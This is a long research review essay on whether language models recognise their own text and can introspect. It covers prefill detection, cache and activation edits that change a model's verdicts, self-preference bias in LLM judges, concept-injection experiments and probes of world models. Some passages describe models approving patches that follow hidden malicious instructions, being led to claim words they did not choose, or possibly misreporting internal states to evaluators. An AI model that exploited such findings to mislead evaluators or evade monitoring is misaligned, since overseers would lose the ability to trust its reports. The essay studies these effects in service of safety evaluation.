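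The researchers also gave the model an opening on a topic it probably would not have chosen. For example, they asked it to describe haggis, took the first words of its answer ("Haggis is") and used them as a prefill for the general question about food. They measured the entropy of the continuation from the 6th token to the 300th, and compared it with the entropy when the same prefill followed the request to describe haggis. In all eight domains, the post-trained model was less confident after the general question. The base model showed the reverse pattern, perhaps because the prefill narrowed down a question it would otherwise have answered in many ways.

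The reversal makes it unlikely that the general question is just harder to continue from. It remains unclear whether the change of topic caused the result. "Haggis is" would be an odd way to start any answer to "Think of a food", and post-training makes some openings much more likely than others. Testing an opening such as "One food I find interesting is haggis" would help separate the effect of the topic from that of the wording.

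### Changing the verdict by editing the cache

Models can also give an explicit verdict on whether someone prefilled their answer. G. and Lindsey told Llama that there was a 50% chance of a prefill, then had it answer a question, examine its answer and give a verdict. When they prefilled an answer to a general question, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99 in the five domains where short prefills reliably triggered detection.

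They then edited the key-value cache. The model read "Think of a food" and its prefilled answer about haggis. Before it judged whether the answer was prefilled, the researchers replaced the keys and values for the user's question with those from a run in which the user had asked for haggis. The probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth. In the reverse test, the model freely chose a food and correctly reported no prefill, but after they swapped in the cache from the request for haggis, it reported that someone had prefilled its answer. They induced such false detections in 8 of 8 domains, counting a domain if the edit worked at any of the timings they tried. When they edited from the first generated token, it worked in 5 of 8.

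G. and Lindsey interpret the edited entries as a stored intention that the model compares with its answer. But the entries also contain the user's request, so after the edit, the later tokens attend to a conversation in which the user asked about haggis and the Assistant talked about something else. Any reader would find that suspicious. The unedited runs are better evidence for an intention, because an answer about haggis satisfies a request to think of a food, yet the model still judged that it had not begun the answer itself, although the awkward opening may again have helped it do so.

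The edits worked even when made after the model had finished its answer, so the verdict depends on a comparison made shortly before the model states it. G. and Lindsey also split the effect of the edit into a part along the directions for entropy and surprise and a part at right angles to them. Adding only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the second part reproduced the full effect. They conclude that explicit detection uses a different mechanism from the implicit recognition that appears in the entropy.

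That conclusion may not extend to every explicit judgement of authorship. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) showed the same model short news summaries and asked whether it had written them. With its activations unedited, the model gave "Me" a probability of 0.85 on its own summaries and 0.16 on summaries by people. Pushing early activations towards low entropy raised both probabilities to about 0.99, and pushing the activations towards high entropy lowered both to about 0.05. Editing the tokens before the summary had a stronger effect than editing the summary itself. Directions for entropy therefore affect one kind of explicit judgement, although they played no part in the test with prefills.

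### Familiar style, low surprise or the Assistant's role

Confidence in the Assistant's role can't fully explain the entropy gap, since Llama also had lower entropy on its own answers in user turns and in plain text. The effect could still start in that role, as it did in OLMo-3 after fine-tuning on example answers.

A model usually assigns high probability to the words in its own text, so it is hard to tell whether it is recognising the text as its own or only responding to that high probability. The same problem arises when developers use models to grade other models' work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reported that three models could identify their own text with better than 50% accuracy, and that models rated it above other texts that human annotators considered equally good. Fine-tuning a model to strengthen or weaken its self-recognition changed its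 preference for its own text roughly in proportion.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) gave a simpler explanation based on perplexity, the exponential of a text's average surprise. In its data, judges favoured text with low perplexity regardless of who wrote it. Perplexity doesn't explain all the bias found in later studies. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examined the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity for each judge. It measured self-preference with a ratio that is above 1 when judges favour themselves, and found 1.48 on a coding benchmark and 1.03 on a health benchmark. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that judges scored identical outputs differently when a label named a different author, which the perplexity of the outputs can't explain.

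G. found that Llama had very low entropy on memorised text such as the Declaration of Independence, where it can predict every next word, but gave "Me" a probability near zero. Low surprise is therefore not enough for a model to identify text as its own. The ideal judge from the start of this section would also give "Me" a probability near zero, because anyone quoting the text would also be likely to produce those words. G. proposes that the model makes a similar comparison between possible authors, but he calls this speculative and did not identify the circuit.

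Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, found that a model's activations carry more information about authorship than perplexity does. They trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on the activations to tell the model's one- or two-sentence news summaries from summaries by people. They scored both methods by AUROC, the chance of ranking a random summary by the model above a random one by a person, so guessing gives 50%. When the input included the original article, both methods scored above 97%. Without it, the probe still scored 99% on Llama-3.1-8B, while perplexity fell to 48%. The comparison included only the model's text and human text, so the probe may have learned to detect machine writing in general rather than that model's writing in particular.

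Familiar style remains a strong explanation for self-recognition, and the evidence that models can distinguish their own style from that of similar models is mixed. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) found that this model could distinguish its text from human text, while its base model could barely do so. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models which of ten models had written a text, and their accuracy was close to chance. In G.'s tests, Llama accepted text as its own when it resembled the default Assistant's writing. It was about as likely to claim summaries by its own base model as those it had written itself, and it gave "Me" a probability of 0.89 on text it had written as a librarian and 0.05 on text it had written as a pirate.

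### Difference in kind or degree

The entropy experiments establish that a base model and its post-trained version assign different probabilities to continuations of the same text, which is a difference in input-output behaviour. The cache edits add evidence about mechanism, but G. and Lindsey report them only for the post-trained model.

The experiments distinguish text that a model is likely to produce from text that it is unlikely to produce. They don't separate writing from reading, since a prefill of exactly the words Llama would have written would lead to the same entropy and the same verdict. The difference between likely and unlikely text is a matter of degree. It grows with model size and training, and varies with the character and the format. A defender of the deflationary view can fairly say that the conditional distribution already contains all of this.

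Safety researchers often prefill a model's reply, writing the opening themselves to see how the model would continue from a situation it rarely reaches on its own. If an unfamiliar opening changes what the model is likely to write next, these tests may not measure what it would do after writing such an opening itself.

### Prefills in newer models

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this on more recent systems in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They wrote 1,527 questions about a model's harmless preferences, such as whether it prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept those that a model answered the same way across seven phrasings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option, placing it in the model's reasoning, the start of its reply or an earlier turn. They measured whether the model said afterwards that someone had tampered with its words, which they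 call detection, and whether it returned to its usual preference, which they call resistance.

When answering immediately, without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the opposing prefills, depending on their position, and never flagged an untouched reply. With the most effective prompting the researchers tried, the model detected 95% of the prefills in its reasoning.

Detection and resistance depended on different features of the text. In one comparison, other models reworded a prefill without changing its argument. In another, the prefill argued either for or against the model's usual preference. The table gives odds ratios, so 4.73 means that rewording by another model multiplied the odds of detection by 4.73.

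| Model | Foreign wording: detection | Opposing preference: detection | Opposing preference: resistance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.73 | 1.74 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.73 | 1.77 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.72 (not significant) | 6.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.99 (not significant) | 3.72 | 13.5 |

In the Claude models, detection depended mainly on style, while foreign wording had no consistent effect on resistance. A model can therefore return to its usual answer without reporting any tampering. Claude Opus 4.5 did this in 28% of cases when the prefill was in an earlier turn. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this could reflect a stable preference rather than recognition.

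When a prefill is harmful, it is even harder to tell why a model disowns it. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of transcripts in which earlier Assistant turns described seriously misaligned actions. The researchers had no comparable transcripts written by the model itself, so they could not tell how often it would have disowned those too. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) found that none of the ten open models it tested reliably disowned harmful replies elicited by a prefill. When models did disown such replies, they relied largely on the mechanisms that make them refuse harmful requests, so they may have been reacting more to the harm than to who wrote the text.

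### Agents that mix their own text with tool results

An agent's context alternates between its own words and text from elsewhere, such as files, web pages and error messages. G. and Lindsey did not test such mixed contexts and warn that their results may not apply to them. If surprising input lowers a model's confidence, every tool result could partly undo the effect of the model's own text, but nobody has measured entropy in such a context. G.'s paper uses the same Llama model as the entropy experiments, so it isn't an independent replication of them.

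The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who showed models transcripts and asked whether they had written the Assistant's turns. Some of the transcripts were long records of agents using tools to fix software in the SWE-bench coding benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 distinguished its own coding transcripts from other models' fairly well but was near chance on ordinary chats, and GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to say they had written a transcript if the agent had solved the task. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly all of the coding transcripts, including most of its own successful ones.

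One apparent success depended on hidden formatting tags that the test software had inserted into GPT-5.2's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags when it explained its verdicts, and removing them substantially changed the results. In separate conversations where the researchers made controlled swaps of single turns, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. But when the researchers just asked models to continue, almost none mentioned the swapped turns.

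In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate code patches and computer actions for correctness or risk. The models tended to give the same action a better rating when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when it appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the code. Merely telling a model that it had written the action had little effect.

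The bias was strongest when the model had generated the action itself, and much weaker or absent for actions by people or other models, so the models must have responded to features of the text or to the preceding context. When models rated patches in a new conversation, the AUROC for separating working patches from broken ones was 0.99. It dropped to 0.89 when a model rated its patch in the same turn that produced it, mostly because broken patches received higher ratings. A developer who tested such a monitor only on other models' code would miss most of this drop.

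## Whether models can report their internal states

A model can judge from the words of a text whether it wrote them. Reporting what was in its activations while it was writing is a different task, and would be more useful for safety. If these reports were reliable, an evaluator could ask a model whether it had recognised a test.

A statement is an introspective report if it meets three conditions:

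1. It is accurate.
2. The internal state it describes causes it, so a different state would have led to a different statement.
3. It does not merely repeat what an observer could infer from the text.

The chatbot that claimed to have silently picked a number from 1 to 10 fails the first condition, because it had not picked one. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives an example that fails the second. A model may truthfully call itself a transformer because developers trained it to, without examining anything inside itself. A chatbot would fail the third if somebody set its temperature so high that its replies became garbled, and it then said that something was wrong with its settings. The statement would be true and the setting would have caused it, but anyone who read the replies could have said the same.

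Some definitions are less strict. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, require only that a self-report be accurate and causally linked to the internal state it describes. They argue that a model describing the process behind its own "creative" writing is not introspecting even by that standard. Song and colleagues, whose objection Lindsey finds compelling, require the model to be more reliable about itself than an outsider who uses no more computation. Without the limit on computation, an outsider with the weights and the text could recompute the model's activations.

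### Why talking to a model is not enough

Suppose a user describes a bereavement and the chatbot replies that it notices something like sadness in itself. Its activations may represent sadness, and that representation may have caused the reply. But an observer who read the same story would guess the same thing, and the training data contain many examples of people saying such things after such stories. The story both produces the internal state and provides enough information to guess it, so the reply doesn't show whether the model relied on the state or the story.

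Editing a model's activations can separate reports that depend on its internal state from reports based on the text alone, because the edit creates a state that the text does not determine. A model that answered from the text alone would give each answer with the same probability in edited and unedited runs. If a model reports noticing something in 20% of the edited runs and none of the unedited runs, the edit must have caused the difference. This reasoning holds only until the edit changes the model's own words, because after that the text differs too.

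### Comparing a model with an outsider

Earlier experiments looked for privileged access, meaning knowledge a model has about itself that outsiders lack. Binder and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, trained a model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character. They trained another model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did. After further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, the model predicted its new behaviour better than its old, although the researchers had not trained it on the new answers to the hypothetical questions. The ability was narrow, and models struggled to predict features of long outputs such as stories.

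A model could predict features of its own answers without reporting an internal state. If someone asks for the second character of its answer, it can work out the answer silently and read off the character. Lindsey prefers to call this self-modelling. He also describes a reply by Song and colleagues, who found that models are better at predicting other models that resemble them. Since a model resembles itself most, it should predict itself best, and they found no advantage in self-prediction beyond what this similarity explains.

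Researchers have also asked models about tendencies instilled by training. In work by Betley and colleagues that Lindsey discusses, models trained to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking, though nothing in the prompt revealed this tendency. But the training might have separately caused the risky choices and the self-description, so that the description did not depend on the tendency. Morris and Plunkett call this causal bypassing, because the intervention causes an accurate report without acting through the state being reported.

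### Injecting concepts into Claude

Lindsey's main experiment uses concept injection. To get a vector for "bread", he recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for 100 other words. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials. He asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. On injection trials, he added the vector to the activations at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply.

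Asking a model whether it detects an injected thought is meant to rule out causal bypassing. A vector for "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread", but it has no obvious connection to the claim that somebody has injected a thought. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Morris and Plunkett consider detection the strongest existing test against bypassing for this reason.

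Lindsey counted a trial as a success if the model replied coherently, claimed to detect an injected concept before mentioning what it was, and named it correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never claimed to detect one.

Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts best when Lindsey injected them about two thirds of the way through its layers. When he injected them later, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without detecting an injection. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best, and much stronger injections made replies incoherent. The model detected abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" most often. Random vectors had to be larger for the model to detect them, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials.

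Each combination of layer and strength had 50 trials, so a 20% success rate means about ten successes, and choosing the best combination afterwards makes the result look better than it is. A second version of the prompt partly addresses this concern. It invited the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so a model that was likely to mention bread could do so without first claiming a detection. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 9 of 50 trials (18%).

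At these rates, a denial tells an evaluator very little. Suppose half of all trials contain an injection, and a model reports a fifth of the injections and never raises a false alarm. When it says "yes", it is always right. When it says "no", the probability of an injection is still

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44.

The explanation in the prompt also helped. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 without it whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

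### Owning up to "bread"

Lindsey also tested whether models use their earlier activations without being asked to introspect. He gave a model a sentence, such as one about a crooked painting, and asked which word came to mind. He then prefilled the model's response with an unrelated word, "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. Models usually answered that it was an accident.

When he injected the vector for "bread" while the model read the original sentence, it more often claimed it had meant to say the word and sometimes invented a reason. Injecting the same vector after the prefill did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on the activations before the word, as it did when G. and Lindsey edited Llama's cache. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect.

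The model's claim was false in these trials because Lindsey had chosen the word himself. The experiment shows that an internal state influences the model's answer about its intentions, and that someone who can edit that state can make the model accept words it did not choose. Injecting worked best at a layer slightly past the middle of Opus 4.1 and had no effect at the layer that was best for detecting thoughts. Lindsey concludes that models probably use several narrow mechanisms instead of one general ability to introspect.

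### A failed replication on Llama

An independent researcher tried the detection test on Llama 3.1 405B and found no successes in 400 trials with two concepts, "love" and "all caps", and no false alarms in 80 control trials. At low strengths, the model wrote coherently without mentioning the concept, and at high strengths it repeated the concept in a stream of nonsense. The researcher tentatively suggested that the ability comes from Anthropic's post-training, probably from the way it builds the Assistant character, and does not appear in every large post-trained model. The researcher also acknowledged that storing the weights as 8-bit numbers might have disrupted the effect.

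Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3-235B and found that both models could sometimes detect the injection. At layer 30, Llama reported an injection in 31.7% of coherent replies and named the right concept in 12.9%. Qwen's detection rate reached 53.9%. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, of which there were 50 for Llama and 30 for Qwen.

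The choice of layer probably explains much of the disagreement. The failed replication mainly tested layer 84 of Llama 3.1 405B's 126 layers, to match the depth that worked for Claude, and also tested layers 70, 90 and 100. Lederman and Mahowald found that Llama's detection rate was lowest at layer 70, at 4.3%, and that it named the right concept in only 0.7% of coherent replies at layer 80. At that rate, 400 trials would produce about three successes. Claude may still be better at this than Llama, but the failed replication does not show that the effect is specific to Anthropic's training.

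### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald doubt that the models can identify the injected concept. When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. The wrong answers were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words unrelated to the injected concept. A model that could partly read the concept might instead give a related word, such as "river" for "ocean".

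They also separated detection from naming. In one test, they replaced the model's initial "Ok" with the concept itself, for example "Bread", which improved naming more than detection at every layer. In another, they stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, and Qwen became much less likely to mention the right concept. This suggests that the models name the concept largely because the vector keeps making that word more likely.

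The same may be true of Claude. Lindsey also thinks that detecting the injection is the interesting part, since steering a model towards a concept normally makes it talk about that concept. Success in his experiment is therefore better evidence that the model detected a disturbance than that it identified the disturbance's content.

### Biased answers and good acting

An injection could also produce a "yes" by making the model's output more random. Suppose the odds of "no" against "yes" are normally 99 to 1. If the injection acts like a temperature of 2, the odds fall to their square root, about 10 to 1. The model then outputs "yes" 9% of the time without having detected anything.

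Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" and found no increase in "yes" answers. This is a weak control if the model is much surer of the answers to these questions than to questions about its internal state. If an injection cut the odds against "yes" by a factor of 1,000, odds of a million to one would fall to 1,000 to one, and "yes" would still be very rare.

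Lederman and Mahowald, focusing on Qwen, used questions closer to the original, such as whether the researcher had injected a thought into another model or had given Qwen the feeling of having hands. At many layers, Qwen answered "yes" about the other model as often as about itself, so its answers there are not evidence of introspection. At layer 30 and one of the higher injection strengths, it claimed to feel that it had hands 29% of the time. It also agreed in 16.3% of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. But at the layers where Qwen rarely answered "yes" about another model, it answered "yes" to the real question more often than to any of these other questions. A bias toward answering "yes" therefore explains some of the effect, and at many layers it may explain all of it.

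Another objection is that a trained character may only talk as if it introspected. A commenter on *skepticism about introspection in llms* argues that base models learn to predict what people say when they introspect, which amounts to "training in acting". Acting could easily explain the details in Claude's replies, such as its description of one injected thought as "overly intense", and Lindsey accepts that such details may be invented. But acting alone can't explain why the model answers differently when the text is the same and only the activations have changed.

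However, the character can affect how readily a model answers "yes". Lindsey found that base models often raised false alarms and had no overall success. Macar and colleagues found that detection was strongest when post-trained models answered as an assistant. They also found features that inhibit reports, and suppressing those features increased detections. When Lederman and Mahowald's models denied an injection, the odds of "yes" at middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in control trials. A low detection rate may therefore reflect a tendency not to answer "yes" as well as a failure to detect the injection.

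In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of this research and repeated the experiments on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy" and argues that other factors explain much of what looks like introspection. He also points out that outsiders can't directly test the most promising models, and says that researchers inside the companies now need to show that their models are different.

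### Counting to five

In one much-repeated story about introspection, the model does not report its internal states. Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply" at the same time. The model wrote the numbers from one to five while the researchers examined its activations. The Indian Express' *AI 'thinking' words it never says* (2026) connects the experiment to research Anthropic published in July 2026.

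*A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of that research, describes a small set of activation patterns, each linked to a word, that the company found with a technique based on the Jacobian. A pattern can be active without the model writing its word, so the counting experiment concerns what researchers can read in the activations while the reply contains only numbers. Claude's reply did not describe its internal state, so the reply can't be right or wrong about that state.

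In a similar earlier experiment, Lindsey told models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". They represented the word more strongly than when he told them not to think about it. In Opus 4 and 4.1, this representation faded to its normal level by the last layer, so it had almost no effect on the output. These models could therefore adjust an internal state on request, which is a different ability from reporting it.

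Anthropic also says that Claude, when asked what it is thinking about, will name the words linked to these patterns, but that it is less able to report other internal states. These patterns arise without an injection, so naming them is closer to the ability that safety evaluators would want. But the question prompts the model to name a word, and an active pattern may simply make its word more likely. In Lindsey's example, researchers stimulate a model to say "love". The model may begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then add "love" without having recognised anything about its own state.

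### What would count as a pass

A convincing test of whether a model can report an injected concept would vary the concept while keeping the text fixed. The model should report "bread" when researchers inject the concept of bread, "ocean" when they inject the concept of ocean, and nothing when they inject nothing. Its wrong guesses should tend to be related to the injected concept. It should also say "yes" to the question about injection much more often than to equally strange questions about hands or other models. In one version of the prompt in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), the model answers 1 for no injection and 2 for an injection, which avoids any bias towards the word "yes".

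The injection should also end before the model begins to answer, so that the vector can't push it directly towards particular words. *Latent Introspection* (2026) used this design with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, so the injection could affect the answer only through what the network had stored from the earlier text. The injection raised the probability of a report, but the signal was strongest in the later layers and fell sharply before the output.

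Training can raise success rates. Macar and colleagues report that Rivera and Africa fine-tuned models to detect injections with up to 95.5% accuracy and to name 71.2% of concepts that were not in the training set, with no false alarms. This is strong evidence that a model can learn to report one kind of disturbance, but much weaker evidence that it can report its ordinary states, because the models were trained on injected vectors, which are not present in normal use.

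To test a model's reports of an ordinary state, researchers would need to measure that state without relying on the model's answers. For example, they could train a probe to detect from the activations whether a model has recognised that it is being tested, and choose conversations in which someone who sees only the text couldn't guess the probe's result. The model's answers would meet all three conditions if they matched the probe's results and changed when researchers edited the state. But Lindsey warns that a model with this ability might also learn to misreport its states, so researchers would still need the probe to check its reports.

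## What counts as an internal representation and what has been found

A probe can check a model's reports about itself only if it reads something that affects what the model does. Researchers can train probes to read a great many things from a network's activations, and some of those things play no part in the output. Three tests of increasing strength help to tell them apart:

1. A probe can read the information from the activations.
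2. Editing the activations that carry the information changes the output in the way the information predicts.
3. The same representation serves different tasks, so one edit correctly changes the answers to several different questions.

Suppose a probe reads "France" from a model's activations while the model completes a sentence about France's capital. If researchers replace the pattern for France with the pattern for China and the model outputs "Beijing", the pattern passes the second test. It passes the third if the same replacement also makes the model output Chinese as the country's language and Asia as its continent. Information that passes only the first test may not be an internal representation, because the model may not use it.

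### How a probe can read what the model ignores

A network that predicts tomorrow's temperature might have a layer with two activations: a, today's temperature, and b, the day of the week, which is there only because it was in the input. If the later layers compute the forecast as 0.9a + 1, a probe can still read the day from b with perfect accuracy, but changing b from Monday to Friday doesn't change the forecast.

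A probe can also compute something that the network doesn't. Suppose the activations contain two values, x and y, each 0 or 1, and the network never compares them. A flexible probe can still learn to detect whether they are equal. A linear probe can't, because it only checks whether a score, w₁x + w₂y + c, exceeds a threshold. The scores for (0,0) and (1,1) have the same sum as the scores for (0,1) and (1,0), namely w₁ + w₂ + 2c. If the first two scores were above the threshold and the other two below it, the sums would differ. Researchers prefer simple probes partly because they can compute less on their own.

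Edits can also mislead. A strong edit may push the model towards a particular word without changing anything it reasons with, as the injected vector for "bread" may have done. An edit can also be too weak to have any effect, even though the model uses the information being edited.

### Boards, rooms and street maps

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in lists of legal moves from the board game Othello. The lists did not include the board, but probes could still read which squares held black or white discs from the network's activations. When the researchers edited the activations to change a disc, the network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the edited board, so the representation passed the second test.

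Flexible probes succeeded, but linear probes did badly. In 2023, Neel Nanda found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A disc's colour depends on both its owner and whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't combine the two, just as it can't compare x and y. Linear probes worked once Nanda trained them to predict ownership instead of colour.

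Later critics argued that Othello-GPT works out the board by combining many rules of thumb, each covering a narrow pattern of moves. This fits the editing results, because narrow rules could still produce a representation of the board that the rest of the network uses. But such a network might fail in unusual games that its rules don't cover, just as an adding program that relies partly on memorised answers might fail on unfamiliar sums.

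In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) looked for a representation of physical space in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They wrote short descriptions such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes recovered the relations almost perfectly. This is weak evidence, because a probe could succeed just by detecting a word such as "above" in the sentence.

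If the model represents space, the directions for "above" and "below" in its activations should be opposites, and adding "above" to "left" should give roughly the direction for "diagonally above and left". When Tehenan and colleagues reduced the layer 24 activations to three dimensions, "above" and "below" were within about 12 degrees of exact opposites, and the sum was within 1 degree of the diagonal. In the full activation space, the same two errors were about 63 and 66 degrees, so the three-dimensional layout describes only a small part of what the activations contain. They also steered the model with these directions and concluded that it uses them. However, they scored this test by matching words in the output, so a vector that only made the word "above" more likely could also have passed.

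A model can predict well and still represent the world incoherently. If 99 out of 100 junctions in a town let drivers go straight on, a program that always predicts "straight on" will name a legal move 99% of the time without representing the town's layout. To test whether a network has a coherent map, researchers can compare its predictions after two routes that end at the same junction. The same turns are possible after both routes, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations.

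Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to networks trained to predict taxi routes in New York. The networks almost always predicted legal turns, but the street map implied by their predictions included streets that don't exist. The networks also became much worse at completing journeys when the researchers forced them to take detours.

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues studied inductive bias, the assumptions that shape how a trained network learns a new task from limited data. They trained a network to predict the orbits of planets, which it did accurately, and then trained it further to predict the forces on them. The forces it learned did not follow Newton's law of gravity. If it had been using that law to predict the orbits, the second task should have been easy to learn. But a network could use the law and still fail this test, if it used the law in a form that further training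 on a different task fails to exploit.

Whether a network learns a coherent model also depends on its architecture. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, trained transformers on sequences of actions from five planning problems. Each action requires certain facts to be true and changes others. For example, opening a door may require it to be unlocked, which depends on whether somebody last locked or unlocked it. To determine which actions are possible next, the network has to find the most recent action that affected each fact.

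Ordinary attention is poorly suited to this. If earlier "lock", "unlock" and "lock" actions all match a query equally well, each receives a weight of 1/3, and the weights shrink further as more actions accumulate. The researchers also tried stick-breaking attention, which gives position j the weight

S(i,j) × Π (1 − S(i,k)),

where S(i,j) is the match between positions i and j, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the product runs over the positions k between them. If all three actions match with a score of 1, the last receives a weight of 1 and the others receive 0.

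A transformer with stick-breaking attention predicted almost perfectly and generalised well. The researchers extracted rules from it that ordinary planning software could use to solve problems with new starting points and goals. Standard transformers failed on long sequences, but the rules extracted from one trained on shorter sequences did work on long ones. A network can therefore contain enough information to reconstruct a correct model of its world and still make mistakes which that model would avoid.

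The training data in these experiments labelled some actions as impossible, whereas ordinary text mostly shows what did come next, so we can't use the results to judge how coherent a chatbot's world model is. Together with the work on maps and orbits, they show that we can't infer a coherent model from good predictions, or rule one out just because a network learned by prediction.

### Who did what to whom

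Many methods assume that an activation vector is a sum of vectors for separate concepts. Such a sum can't fully represent a sentence, because adding the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" gives the same result in any order, so a model couldn't distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats".

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks instead pair each word with a role. They used a formula that represents a whole structure as

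W(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b,

where f_i is the vector for a word, r_i is the vector for its role, and W and b rescale and shift the result. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, which gives a grid of numbers. Suppose "cats" is (1, 0), "dogs" is (0, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes a grid with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), while "dogs chase cats" has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Without roles, both would be (1, 1).

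The researchers first looked at the activations for the full stop after a sentence or list in seven language models, including GPT-2, Gemma and Llama. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the preceding words from these activations, and it reconstructed simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" perfectly. They then replaced the activations with the output of their formula, and the reconstructions remained accurate. A version of the formula that gave every word the same role did poorly wherever word order mattered. This experiment passes only the first test, because the separate network read the activations, rather than the language model itself.

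The second test used one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. The researchers replaced the model's activations for the variable parts of the input, at every layer, with the formula's output. Accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task. They also edited individual word-role pairs. In −2 + 3 × −4, for example, changing the representation of 3 to that of 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and such edits worked 97.8% of the time. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90%.

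The edits to roles are the most informative. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers could subtract the vector for "polite" describing the object and add the vector for "polite" describing the subject. The model then behaved as if its input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Edits that moved an adjective worked 98% of the time, and edits that moved a whole relative clause worked 96% of the time, even though the model also had to change a verb from singular to plural.

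McCoy and colleagues then checked whether the formula had just stored a separate vector for each pairing of word and role. They withheld some pairings when fitting it, such as the letter C in third place, and tested it on inputs that contained them. If words and roles did not combine systematically, the formula could at best match the n leftover words to the n empty places at random, which would be right 1/n! of the time, or one time in six for three unfamiliar pairings. For GPT-OSS, the formula did much better than this as the number of unfamiliar pairings grew, on every task except arithmetic.

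People chose the roles in advance, and the sentences came from simple templates, so it is unclear how well the formula would describe ordinary text. The researchers fitted the formula separately to each task. The third test requires a role vector from one task to work in another, and they did not test this. Systematic representations also don't guarantee systematic behaviour. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier networks that were trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject and often made mistakes when it appeared as an object.

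### A rhyme before its line

We can't tell from the verse about Rutherford B. Hayes whether Claude chose its rhyme in advance. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers tested whether an earlier Claude model did so when it wrote a couplet about a carrot. They found that "rabbit" was active as a possible rhyme before the model began the second line. When they suppressed it, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

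To trace how the plan affected the line, the researchers used a replacement model, which imitates the original network using parts that are easier to interpret. The imitation is imperfect. It also takes the original's attention weights as given, so it does not explain why the network attended to one word rather than another. A diagram based on it may therefore miss part of the computation. The researchers suppressed "rabbit" in the original network, so the evidence from that experiment does not depend on the diagram being complete.

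### The Jacobian lens

A more recent method, the Jacobian lens, reads words from the activations without building a replacement. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the full paper behind the Anthropic summary in the story about counting to five.

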